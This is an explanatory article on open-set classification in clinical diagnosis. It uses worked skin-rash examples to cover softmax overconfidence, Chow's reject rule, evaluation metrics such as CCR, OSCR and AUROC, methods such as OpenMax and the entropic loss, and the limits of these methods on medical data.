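# Open-set classification for clinical diagnosis: rejecting conditions a model was never trained on

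## Why a diagnosis model needs to be able to answer "none of the above"

Open-set classification is the machine-learning problem of sorting inputs into a fixed list of categories when some inputs belong to no category on the list. An open-set model either names a category or answers "none of the above". In clinical diagnosis, the categories are diseases, and the input may be a set of symptoms, a photograph of a rash, an X-ray or a recording of brain activity. A known condition is one that developers trained the model to diagnose. An unknown condition is absent from the training data and appears only in testing or use. Answering "none of the above" is called rejection, and a rejected case goes to a clinician or to further tests.

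An ordinary diagnosis model cannot answer "none of the above" because its developers assume that every future patient will have one of the conditions in the training data. This is called the closed-set, or closed-world, assumption. Suppose a company trains a model on photographs of eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. A patient then sends in a picture of mycosis fungoides, a rare lymphoma of the skin whose early patches can look like eczema. The model can only choose among the three conditions it was trained on, so the patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The company may not notice this problem in testing, because its tests measure only closed-set accuracy, which is accuracy on known conditions.

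Training a model on more conditions helps only up to a point. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019), a study of symptom checkers, reports that the ICD, the international catalogue of diagnoses, has over 14,000 codes, and a few thousand even after clinically similar codes are merged. *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (Ge and Wang, 2021) notes that hundreds of skin conditions exist, while the largest public skin dataset of the time covered eight. In the tele-dermatology cases used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer conditions together made up the remaining 20%. New diseases also appear, as *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (Liu, Xu and Zhang, 2023) points out, so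 even a complete list would become incomplete.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

The usual last step of a neural network prevents the model from giving the lymphoma patient a low probability for every disease on its list. The network first computes a raw score for each disease, which can be any number. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities always add up to 1.

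Suppose the raw scores are 4 for eczema, 1 for psoriasis and 0 for ringworm. Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by this total gives about 94%, 5% and 2% (they add up to 101% because of rounding). The softmax confidence is the highest of these, 94%.

The probabilities always sum to one over the diseases on the list, which is why *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes softmax as relying on the closed-world assumption. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because its output depends only on the differences between them. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same 94%, 5% and 2%. If an unfamiliar rash produced low scores for every disease, nobody could tell from the softmax output.

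So the 94% answers a narrower question than it seems to. It is the probability of eczema *given that* the patient has eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. The probability a doctor wants has two factors:

P(eczema | patient) = P(eczema | disease is on the list, patient) × P(disease is on the list | patient)

An ordinary classifier computes only the first factor. It can't learn the second, because every patient in the training data had a disease on the list. If the chance that this patient's disease is on the list is only 10%, the probability of eczema is about 9%, but the screen still shows 94%. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this decomposition to explain why classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. It also quotes an earlier observation that a classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, named a digit with 91% probability.

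Softmax confidence is still useful because unknown inputs often get lower values than known ones. Guha Roy and colleagues describe it as a baseline that is widely used because it is simple and performs well. But whether an unknown input gets a lower value depends on the input, and training on known conditions does not ensure that it will.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of letting a classifier decline is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow gave the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong diagnosis cost 1 and a rejection cost d, some fraction of that. If the most probable disease has probability p, naming it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of naming it is 1 − p. Rejecting costs d. Rejection is therefore cheaper whenever 1 − p is greater than d, or in other words:

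reject when the highest probability is below 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the model rejects a case when its highest softmax probability is below 0.8. Suppose a patient's raw scores are 2 for eczema, 1.8 for psoriasis and 0 for ringworm. Softmax converts these to 51%, 42% and 7%, so the model rejects the case. This is sensible, since a guess of eczema would be wrong about half the time. The rule is also optimal in that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer cases.

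That optimality depends on Chow's assumption that all the classes and their probabilities are known in advance, as Dalitz (2009) notes in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. Under that assumption, the only reason to reject a case is doubt between the known classes. The assumption fails for the lymphoma patient, whose 94% score for eczema is well above the 0.8 threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would reject this case, but it would also reject every eczema patient who scores 0.94 and miss the next unknown condition that scores 0.97.

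*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that thresholding softmax confidence can fail whatever the threshold. In a version of its counterexample, the three listed diseases are equally probable for each of two patients, but the first patient has a 1% chance of having something off the list and the second has a 99% chance. Softmax gives each disease one third for both patients, so any threshold treats them alike, though the second almost certainly needs a rejection. The best rule adds a term to Chow's for how common such a patient is among unknown conditions relative to known ones. When every error has a loss of 1, this means multiplying the softmax confidence by P(disease is on the list | patient) before comparing it with 1 − d. For the lymphoma patient, the product is 0.94 × 0.1, or about 0.09,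 far below 0.8.

That extra factor is hard to obtain. Dalitz observes that one cannot estimate the distribution of unknown classes from training data that contains none of them. Some developers train on stand-ins for the unknown classes, using an additional "background" output or a loss that flattens the probabilities. Others rely on assumptions. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, extend Chow's calculation to unknowns by choosing a prior probability that a case is unknown and assuming that unknown cases are spread evenly across the space of features the network computes. Real diseases are unlikely to be spread this way, because a rare rash resembles common rashes more than it resembles a random point in that space.

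Even when every condition is known, Chow's rule depends on reliable probabilities. Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested rejecting uncertain predictions on intensive-care data and found that it could make performance substantially worse. The models assigned high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, especially for conditions with few training cases.

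The cost d is also hard to estimate. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* assumes that rejecting a common known disease is better than misdiagnosing a rare unknown one, which seems right for a symptom checker that can refer people onwards. But a rejection may itself do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a finding by Jabbour and colleagues that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. If that finding holds widely, d is larger than most papers assume.

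### Four reasons to withhold a diagnosis

A model may reject a case because it is unclear which known condition the patient has, or because the patient has a condition the model was never trained on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In a clinic, it helps to distinguish two further reasons, because whoever receives the rejected case would respond differently to each.

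A case is ambiguous when the evidence fits two or more listed diseases. A test that tells those diseases apart would resolve the ambiguity, and the model's probabilities indicate which diseases to test for. When the patient has a condition the model wasn't trained on, those probabilities are misleading. The lymphoma patient needs a dermatologist or a biopsy, but a doctor who relies on "94% eczema" would begin with the wrong disease.

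The input may be unsuitable for the model. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, distinguish unrelated images, such as a wrist X-ray given to a chest X-ray model, from badly prepared ones, such as a blurry picture or a side view when the model expects a front view. Taking a new picture usually solves the problem. Yet Wollek and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, found that a chest X-ray classifier trained only on relevant images treated irrelevant ones as relevant.

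Finally, information may be missing. Early in a consultation, the symptoms so far may fit many diseases, and one more answer from the patient could decide between them. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between clinician and patient and repeatedly chooses whether to defer or commit to a diagnosis. MediQ, an earlier system it discusses, can generate a follow-up question for the patient instead of an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues count missing features as a source of ambiguity, which is mathematically fair, but in practice this kind of doubt differs because waiting or asking can resolve it.

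A single confidence score mixes all four reasons together, but some methods can partly separate them. The method in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) handles two possible labels, such as two diseases. It provisionally gives the patient each label in turn and computes what share of the cases so far look at least as strange as this patient would with that label. The disease remains a possible diagnosis if the share is above a chosen level, such as 5%. The method rejects the case as ambiguous if both diseases remain and as novel if neither does. An empty result could still come from either a new disease or a smudged lens, and the guarantees on the method's error rate assume that new patients come from the same population as earlier ones.

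### Near and far unknowns

Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the known conditions. For the rash model, another skin disease is a near unknown, and a photograph of a chair is an extreme example of a far one. Much of the literature calls both "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data unlike the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction, describes near samples as close to the boundary of the training data, where a model easily confuses them with familiar ones, and far samples as very easy to detect.

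Ge and Wang give clinical examples along this range. The nearest is a rare skin condition shown to a model trained on common ones, which can happen even when a careful doctor is using the model. Further out, a staff member picks the wrong type of image from a platform that stores all types together, and sends a photograph of a retina to the skin model. The furthest is an everyday photograph that a patient uploads by mistake to a screening service with no clinician watching.

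A method that is excellent at rejecting pictures of chairs may therefore be of little use for detecting a disease it wasn't trained on, such as lymphoma. Cao and colleagues found that many methods dealt adequately with unrelated images and badly prepared chest X-rays, but none did significantly better than guessing on properly prepared X-rays showing an unseen disease. A single score for "detecting unknowns" means little unless the reader knows which unknowns the testers chose.

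A condition the model was trained on can also appear in an unfamiliar form, such as psoriasis on a skin tone missing from the training photographs or a known lung disease imaged on a new scanner. Hsu and colleagues distinguish these changes in form from new classes, but concede that a model generally cannot tell the two apart. Medical benchmarks have begun to put the changed forms in their own category. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging tests, separates them from both near and far unknowns.

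### How to score a model that can reject

A fair score has to count both misdiagnosed unknown conditions and rejected known ones, because a model can avoid the first error by rejecting everyone and the second by rejecting no one. The table shows how the rash model handles ten invented patients, five with known conditions and five with unknown ones, at a threshold of 0.80.

| Patient | True condition | Top diagnosis | Softmax confidence | Result at 0.80 |
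|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eczema (known) | Eczema | 0.97 | Accepted, right |
| 2 | Psoriasis (known) | Psoriasis | 0.92 | Accepted, right |
| 3 | Ringworm (known) | Ringworm | 0.85 | Accepted, right |
| 4 | Eczema (known) | Psoriasis | 0.81 | Accepted, wrong |
| 5 | Psoriasis (known) | Psoriasis | 0.62 | Rejected |
| 6 | Mycosis fungoides (unknown) | Eczema | 0.94 | Accepted, wrong |
| 7 | Scabies (unknown) | Eczema | 0.74 | Rejected |
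| 8 | Lupus rash (unknown) | Psoriasis | 0.66 | Rejected |
| 9 | Pityriasis rosea (unknown) | Ringworm | 0.58 | Rejected |
| 10 | Shingles (unknown) | Ringworm | 0.45 | Rejected |

The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known cases that the model both accepts and diagnoses correctly. Patients 1, 2 and 3 meet both conditions, so the CCR is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The model misdiagnosed patient 4, and it rejected patient 5 even though its diagnosis was correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown cases to which the model wrongly assigns a known diagnosis. This happened only with patient 6, so the rate is 1 out of 5, or 20%.

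Raising the threshold lets fewer unknown cases through but can also lower the CCR. At 0.95, the model accepts no unknown cases, but the CCR is only 20%. At 0.60, the CCR is 80% and the false acceptance rate is 60%. With no threshold, the model accepts every unknown case and the CCR is still 80%, which is the closed-set accuracy. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) proposed plotting the CCR against the false acceptance rate over all thresholds, which they called the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve. Two models can then be compared by their CCRs at the same tolerable false acceptance rate.

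The choice of that rate can matter a lot. In one of their tests, a network for classifying handwritten digits was also given characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Using softmax confidence, the network correctly classified 90% of the digits at a false acceptance rate of 10%, but only 8% at a rate of 1%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random known case scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Patient 1 outscores all five unknown cases, patients 2, 3 and 4 outscore four each, and patient 5 outscores two, so the AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76. Patient 4's wrong diagnosis doesn't lower it. If the model mistook every known disease for another with the same confidence, its AUROC would still be 0.76, but its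 CCR would be zero. Liu and colleagues report closed-set accuracy and OSCR alongside AUROC, which helps reveal misdiagnoses that AUROC ignores.

Developers have to set the rejection threshold before any unknown case arrives. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a study of seizures in brain recordings, sets it using known seizure types from patients held back from training. This approach is common and legitimate, but it controls only how many known cases the model rejects. The false acceptance rate still depends on which unknown conditions appear.

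Many papers call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate", which can be confusing because a false positive in medicine is usually a healthy person whose test indicates disease. Patient 6, whose lymphoma the model missed, is a false positive in the open-set sense, but a doctor would call this a false negative for lymphoma. Narasimhan and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error, in which the model wrongly flags a known case as unknown.

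The CCR and the false acceptance rate are suitable for comparing models because neither depends on how common unknown conditions are. But a doctor looking at an accepted diagnosis wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that does depend on how common they are. For example, a better model than the one in the table might diagnose 90% of known cases correctly, misdiagnose 2% and reject 8%, with a false acceptance rate of 20%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 10 have unknown conditions, it would accept about 913 cases, and 891 of those diagnoses, or 98%, would be right. If 200 of the 1,000 had unknown conditions, as in the tele-dermatology cases, 93% of accepted diagnoses would be right. If half did, as in many test sets, 80% would be.

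The share of rejected patients who have a condition the model never learned changes even more, from about one in ten when 10 of 1,000 cases are unknown to about seven in ten when 200 are. The other rejected patients have ordinary listed diseases.

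## Methods brought over from computer vision

Medical researchers took most of their rejection methods from computer vision, where others had developed them on photographs of everyday objects and on handwritten digits. Scheirer, Rocha, Sapkota and Boult published the usual formulation of the problem in 2013. An ordinary classifier only has to make few errors on known classes, but under their formulation it must also keep open space risk low. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes this as the risk of labeling data far from any known training sample. The two aims conflict. A model that diagnosed eczema only in photographs almost identical to its training photographs would have very little open space risk, but it would miss most cases of eczema.

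As Bendale and Boult note, the definition prescribes neither a distance for deciding what counts as "far" nor a space in which to measure it, and later methods differ mainly in these two choices. Comparing pixels helps little because two photographs of the same rash in different light can differ in every pixel. Researchers instead compare either the raw scores or the features, which are the numbers (often several hundred) that a network computes from an image just before the raw scores.

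In practice, a medical team's choice of method depends on whether it has any data on conditions outside the model's scope. Some methods need training cases only from the known classes, while others also need cases from some out-of-scope classes, called extra classes, to stand in for the unknown ones.

### Training on known classes only

The simplest method rejects an input when its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. This works only if the model spreads an unknown input's probability over several known classes, so that none gets much. Bendale and Boult argue that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. They also point out that the threshold does not limit open space risk. If the raw score for eczema rises and the others stay the same, the softmax probability of eczema rises too, however far the image is from every training photograph.

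Their alternative, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe it as the first deep-learning approach to the problem. OpenMax uses the whole pattern of raw scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually produces high scores for other sharks and for whales too, and low scores for baseballs. An image that produces a high hammerhead score without the rest of this pattern is suspicious. The method has four steps:

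1. For each class, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their raw scores, which gives a typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure how far each of these images is from the class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the top 20 per class in Bendale and Boult's experiments). This curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It converts any distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
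3. For a new image, compute the outlier probability for each of the top-scoring classes, and transfer that share of the class's raw score to an additional "unknown" class. Lower-ranked classes give up a smaller share.
4. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the one for "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

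Suppose the rash model gives the lymphoma patient raw scores of 4 for eczema, 1 for psoriasis and 0 for ringworm. For simplicity, we revise only the top score. If the outlier probability for eczema is 0.9, its score drops from 4 to 0.4, and the other 3.6 points go to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" 88% and eczema 4%, so the model rejects the case. If the lymphoma produces nearly the same pattern as eczema, the outlier probability might be only 0.1. Eczema would then get 88% and "unknown" 4%, so the model would diagnose eczema.

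Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test set had 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get very high softmax confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, which are unlikely to appear in a clinic. OpenMax assumes that an unknown input will have a pattern of scores far from that of the class it most resembles. Bendale and Boult concede that it will probably not reject fine-grained variants of known classes, and a lymphoma that looks like eczema is this kind of variant.

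OpenMax provably limits open space risk, at least when distance is measured between patterns of raw scores. But this guarantee may matter little in practice. In *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020) plotted the features of a small digit-recognition network and found that unknown images rarely fell in the remote regions where softmax is wrongly confident. Most clustered around the origin, close to where the known classes meet.

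### Scores computed from a trained network

Two simple scores retain the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. One is the maximum logit, which is just the highest raw score ("logit" is the technical name for a raw score). The other is the energy score, which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces to a 2020 paper. If f₁ to f_K are the raw scores for K known classes, the energy is

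E(x) = −ln(exp f₁ + exp f₂ + … + exp f_K)

and the model rejects inputs whose energy is too high. For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 58.3, so the energy is −4.07. For scores of −6, −9 and −10, it is 5.93. Softmax gives eczema 94% in both cases, but an energy threshold of 0 would accept the first patient and reject the second. Both scores assume that unknown inputs produce weak responses from the network. Vaze and colleagues note that earlier work did find weaker responses to unknown images on average.

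Other scores measure distance in the space of features. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from a patient's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much each feature usually varies. Let z be the patient's features, μ_c the average for class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and which ones vary together. The score is

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

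Suppose one feature measures redness and typically varies by 2 within a class, while another measures scaling and typically varies by 0.5, independently of redness. A patient whose redness is 2 above the class average adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score. A patient whose scaling is 2 above average adds (2/0.5)² = 16, because a difference of 2 is far more unusual for scaling than for redness. The method assumes that each known class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that unknown conditions lie outside them.

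The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance from the patient's features to those of the closest training case:

N(x) = the smallest value, over all training cases i, of ‖z − zᵢ‖²

Many versions of the nearest-neighbor score measure the distance to the tenth or fiftieth closest training case instead of the closest, so that one odd training case cannot make everything near it seem known. The score assumes only that unknown conditions fall where training cases are sparse.

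All of these are post-hoc scores, so a hospital can add them to an existing classifier without retraining it. Their main limitation is that they rely on the features the network has already learned. If the network gives an unknown disease the same features as eczema, no calculation on those features can separate the two.

### Training on extra classes as well

The oldest way to use extra classes is to add one output to the network, called the background class, and train it on all the extra cases together. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trace the idea to a 1990 paper on handwritten characters. For the rash model, this would be a fourth output called "other", which its developers might train on photographs of scabies and shingles.

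Dhamija and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the extra classes represent the unknown ones so well that a network which puts extra cases in the background class will also put new kinds of unknown case there. Suppose scabies is one of the extra conditions, and a photograph of it gets raw scores of 4 for eczema, 1 and 0 for the two remaining known diseases, and 8 for the background class, "other". Softmax gives "other" 98%, so training has succeeded, even though the eczema score is still 4. A photograph of pityriasis rosea, which was not among the extra conditions, might get the same scores for the known diseases but 0 for "other". The model would then diagnose eczema with 92% probability.

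Dhamija and colleagues' entropic open-set loss has no additional output. A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a known case, the entropic loss is the usual one, −ln of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For an extra case, it is the average of −ln p over all C known classes:

J = −(1/C) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C)

For a training example from outside the known classes, the loss is the average of −ln p over the known classes, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With three known classes, the minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the raw scores are 4 for eczema and 1 and 0 for the other two classes, the values of −ln p are 0.07, 3.07 and 4.07, and the loss is about 2.40. The gradient of the loss with respect to each raw score is that class's probability minus 1/C, where C is the number of known classes. This is 0.936 − 0.333 ≈ 0.60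 for eczema and about −0.3 for each of the other two, so training lowers the eczema score and raises the others until the scores are equal. In use, the model rejects any case whose softmax confidence is below a threshold.

The entropic loss has an advantage over a background class because it doesn't require unknown cases to resemble each other. A background class requires the network to map all of them, from scabies to shingles, to one region of feature space. With the entropic loss, an unknown case can share features with eczema, provided the response is weak. The method still assumes that a network trained to spread probability evenly across the known conditions for the extra classes will do the same for new ones.

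The Objectosphere loss extends the entropic loss by controlling the length of the feature vector, ‖F‖, which measures how strongly the network responds. It adds a penalty with weight λ:

- for a known case, λ × (ξ − ‖F‖)² if ‖F‖ is less than a chosen minimum ξ, and nothing otherwise
- for an extra case, λ × ‖F‖²

With ξ = 10, a known case of length 7 and an extra case of length 3 would each add 9λ to the loss, while a known case of length 12 would add nothing. Shrinking the features works because, when a network's last layer has no constant terms, features of zero produce raw scores of zero and therefore equal probabilities. In a digit-recognition network, Dhamija and colleagues measured average feature lengths of 95 for known images and 32 for unknown ones with ordinary training, 50 and 1.5 with the entropic loss, and 77 and 2.2 with Objectosphere. A scaled variant multiplies softmax confidence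 by the feature length before applying the threshold.

Objectosphere requires choosing λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the extra classes and checking the result on the other half, which leaves few cases for each step when extra cases are scarce.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced at about the same time, uses the same idea as the entropic loss. As Guha Roy and colleagues describe it, developers take the average training loss on known cases and add a weight times the average loss on extra cases. The added term pushes the output for extra cases towards equal probabilities. Developers choose the weight according to how much accuracy on known classes they will risk for better rejection.

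### What Dhamija and colleagues found on images

Dhamija and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the extra classes. The unknown images were Devanagari characters, letters in printed typefaces, and photographs of objects. In the second, they trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The extra classes were half the categories in a related dataset, CIFAR-100, and the unknown images were either the other half or photographs of house numbers. The table shows the correct classification rate (CCR) at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

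| Known classes | Unknown classes | Softmax threshold | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Printed letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits | Object photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Animals and vehicles | Other CIFAR-100 categories | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

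In the digit experiments, all three methods that use extra classes beat the softmax threshold, and the entropic loss beat the background class. With photographs as the known classes, the entropic loss barely beat the background class overall, and it was slightly worse at a false acceptance rate of 10% (59% versus 60%). When the unknown images were house numbers, it did worse than the plain softmax threshold at all four false acceptance rates tested. The scaled variant of Objectosphere did best on photographs, with a CCR of 43% when the unknowns were the other CIFAR-100 categories and 55% when they were house numbers.

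The poor result on house numbers may be due to the extra classes, which contained objects but no digits. Another of their experiments supports this. A digit network trained with letters as the extra class also learned to reject photographs of objects, but one trained with photographs did not learn to reject letters. Extra classes seem to help most when they resemble the known classes. For the rash model, this would mean collecting photographs of other rashes, since healthy skin or household objects would teach it little about rejecting lymphoma.

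### Whether the gains last on larger datasets

Results on ten classes of small images are a poor guide to how a model will perform when it must distinguish dozens of diseases. Roady and colleagues trained a network on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet categories and tested it on three kinds of unknown, from easiest to hardest: random noise, photographs from other datasets, and the remaining 500 ImageNet categories. They used indoor scenes as extra classes, training with an entropic loss and a penalty on feature length. They measured the area under the curve of correct classification rate (CCR) against false acceptance rate. Because the CCR cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, which was roughly 78%, the best possible area is about 0.78.

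With ordinary training and a softmax threshold, the area was 0.71 for outdoor scenes, 0.69 for the unseen ImageNet categories and 0.79 for noise. Training on the extra classes raised the first two figures by only about 0.03 each and lowered the third to 0.75. With ordinary training, OpenMax came within 0.001 of the softmax threshold on all three tests. The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the threshold on the unseen categories, at 0.50, but Roady and colleagues computed it from the last layer only, while the original method combined several layers.

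ODIN was the best post-hoc method in their comparison. It makes two changes to the softmax threshold. It divides the raw scores by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax, and it alters the image slightly to increase the network's confidence, which tends to rise more for known images than for unknown ones. ODIN reached 0.71 on the unseen categories with ordinary training and 0.74 with extra classes. Much of its gain came from the temperature, which adds almost no computation.

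In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues ran a stricter test, evaluating each network separately on new images of the extra classes and on classes that had never appeared in training. In one experiment the known classes were dog breeds, the extra classes were other four-legged animals, and the unknown classes included vehicles and food. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the entropic loss raised the CCR from 19% to 60% when the images to reject came from the extra classes, but only from 32% to 41% when they came from the unknown classes. The network had mostly learned to reject the kinds of animals in its training data. A medical study that tests a model on the same extra conditions it trained on will therefore make the model look much better at rejecting unfamiliar conditions than it is.

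In the hardest experiment by Bisgin and colleagues, the unknown classes resembled the known ones. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the CCR was 54% for the softmax threshold, 55% for the background class and 57% for the entropic loss. Adding OpenMax barely improved any of these. They conclude that when known and unknown classes are similar, none of the methods they tested is a reasonable improvement on thresholding softmax confidence. The entropic loss was generally better than the background class across their experiments, but the difference was small in this one, which is the closest to medicine.

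The measure also affected which method seemed best. With ordinary training in the dog experiment, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than OpenMax (0.97 against 0.92). But at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, OpenMax correctly classified 28% of the dogs, while the maximum logit correctly classified 14%. On these results, a clinic that can tolerate very few missed unknown conditions would prefer OpenMax.

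### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues suggested that some of the apparent advantage of specialised methods may have come from better training of the underlying classifier. They trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC for rejection. They then improved the training of an ordinary classifier, using longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and a few other standard techniques. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown categories, this raised the AUROC of the softmax threshold from 0.58 to 0.83. A leading specialised method had scored 0.78, and it also reached 0.83 when given the same improved training.

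They also tested networks of many designs on ImageNet, where the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Their theoretical explanation is that more accurate models should be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration concerns known classes, so the argument also depends on the assumption that unknown inputs get low confidence.

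The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones mattered more than how many unknown classes there were. Increasing the number of unknown ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.006, while choosing categories closer to the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06. On a dataset of bird species, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 for unknown species that looked unlike the known ones and 0.79 for those that shared features with them, such as bill shape. Distinguishing similar bird species is much closer to distinguishing rashes than the tasks in the usual benchmarks are.

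The more recent *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc scores on 56 networks that had the same design and ImageNet training images but different training procedures. Average AUROC rose with accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version of the network, and then declined slightly. Most of the networks below that level had been through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to deliberately altered images but lowers its accuracy. Vaze and colleagues had also varied the design, so their correlation may partly reflect larger networks being better at both classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

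Krumpl and colleagues trace part of the decline to techniques such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images. These techniques raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the network's highest raw outputs, so known and unknown images become harder to separate. This hurt scores based on the network's outputs more than scores based on the geometry of its features. No score was best for every network, so a medical team can't assume that a score chosen from a published ranking will suit a classifier trained differently.

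Changing the training objective has not reliably improved results either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared ordinary training with three alternatives, two of which directly train the network to place images of the same class close together. Ordinary training gave the most consistent AUROC for both near and far unknowns, but each objective was paired with its own rejection score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. New post-hoc scores continue to appear, and *COSTARR* (2025) reports that its score outperformed softmax confidence, the maximum logit and several newer methods on networks trained on ImageNet. Still, as of 2026, an ordinary classifier with a simple score remains hard to beat, especially when the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

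### Why medical data may break the assumptions

Ge and Wang observe that medical images of one condition vary a lot, while the differences between conditions are small. This weakens every method that relies on unknown cases being far from the known ones or producing a weak response. Roady and colleagues explain that the features may also be at fault, because a network becomes sensitive to whatever distinguishes its known classes and ignores other variation. For example, early mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma, can cause fine wrinkling of the skin. If wrinkling doesn't help to distinguish eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, training doesn't push the rash model to represent it. The lymphoma may then fall in the middle of the eczema cases, where the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores will both make it look familiar. Training on extra conditions could teach the network to detect wrinkling, but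 only if some of those conditions cause it.

Clinical datasets also have few cases per class. OpenMax fits its curve to the 20 most distant images of each class, which is reasonable when a class has about 1,000 images, as in ImageNet. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, the rarest known seizure type had on average 151 training recordings, each 15 seconds long, from only seven patients. The 20 most distant recordings could all come from one or two people, and the curve would then describe those people more than the seizure type. The Mahalanobis score has a similar problem because that study's network produces 256 features, so a full covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries to estimate. Pooling the four known seizure types, as the standard method does, gives about 6,200 recordings, but they come from only 143 patients.

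Images of extra conditions can be even scarcer, and some of the out-of-scope skin conditions in Guha Roy and colleagues' data had only a single case. Ge and Wang excluded methods that need extra classes from their evaluation because ethical restrictions and the need for expert labels make such images hard to obtain. They also rejected the common substitute of generating artificial images, arguing that these don't preserve the visible signs of disease.

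Finally, medical classes differ greatly in size. The most common seizure type in the EEG study had 69 training patients, almost ten times as many as the rarest. A new patient with the rarest type is likely to be further from the nearest training case, so a single distance threshold may reject patients with rare known conditions much more often than patients with common ones. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. Roady and colleagues found almost no benefit from this, but their ImageNet classes all had between 732 and 1,300 training images, so they didn't test it on classes that differ greatly in size.

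Unequal class sizes also complicate training on extra conditions. When Bisgin and colleagues trained a background class, they had to give its cases less weight so that the network wouldn't learn mainly the background. They didn't do this for the entropic loss, and closed-set accuracy fell from 68% to 66% in one experiment and from 78% to 76% in another. Anyone training a diagnosis model on a few common conditions and a large mixed collection of rare ones would face the same choice about weighting, and with more weight on the rare conditions, the model could correctly diagnose fewer cases of the common ones.

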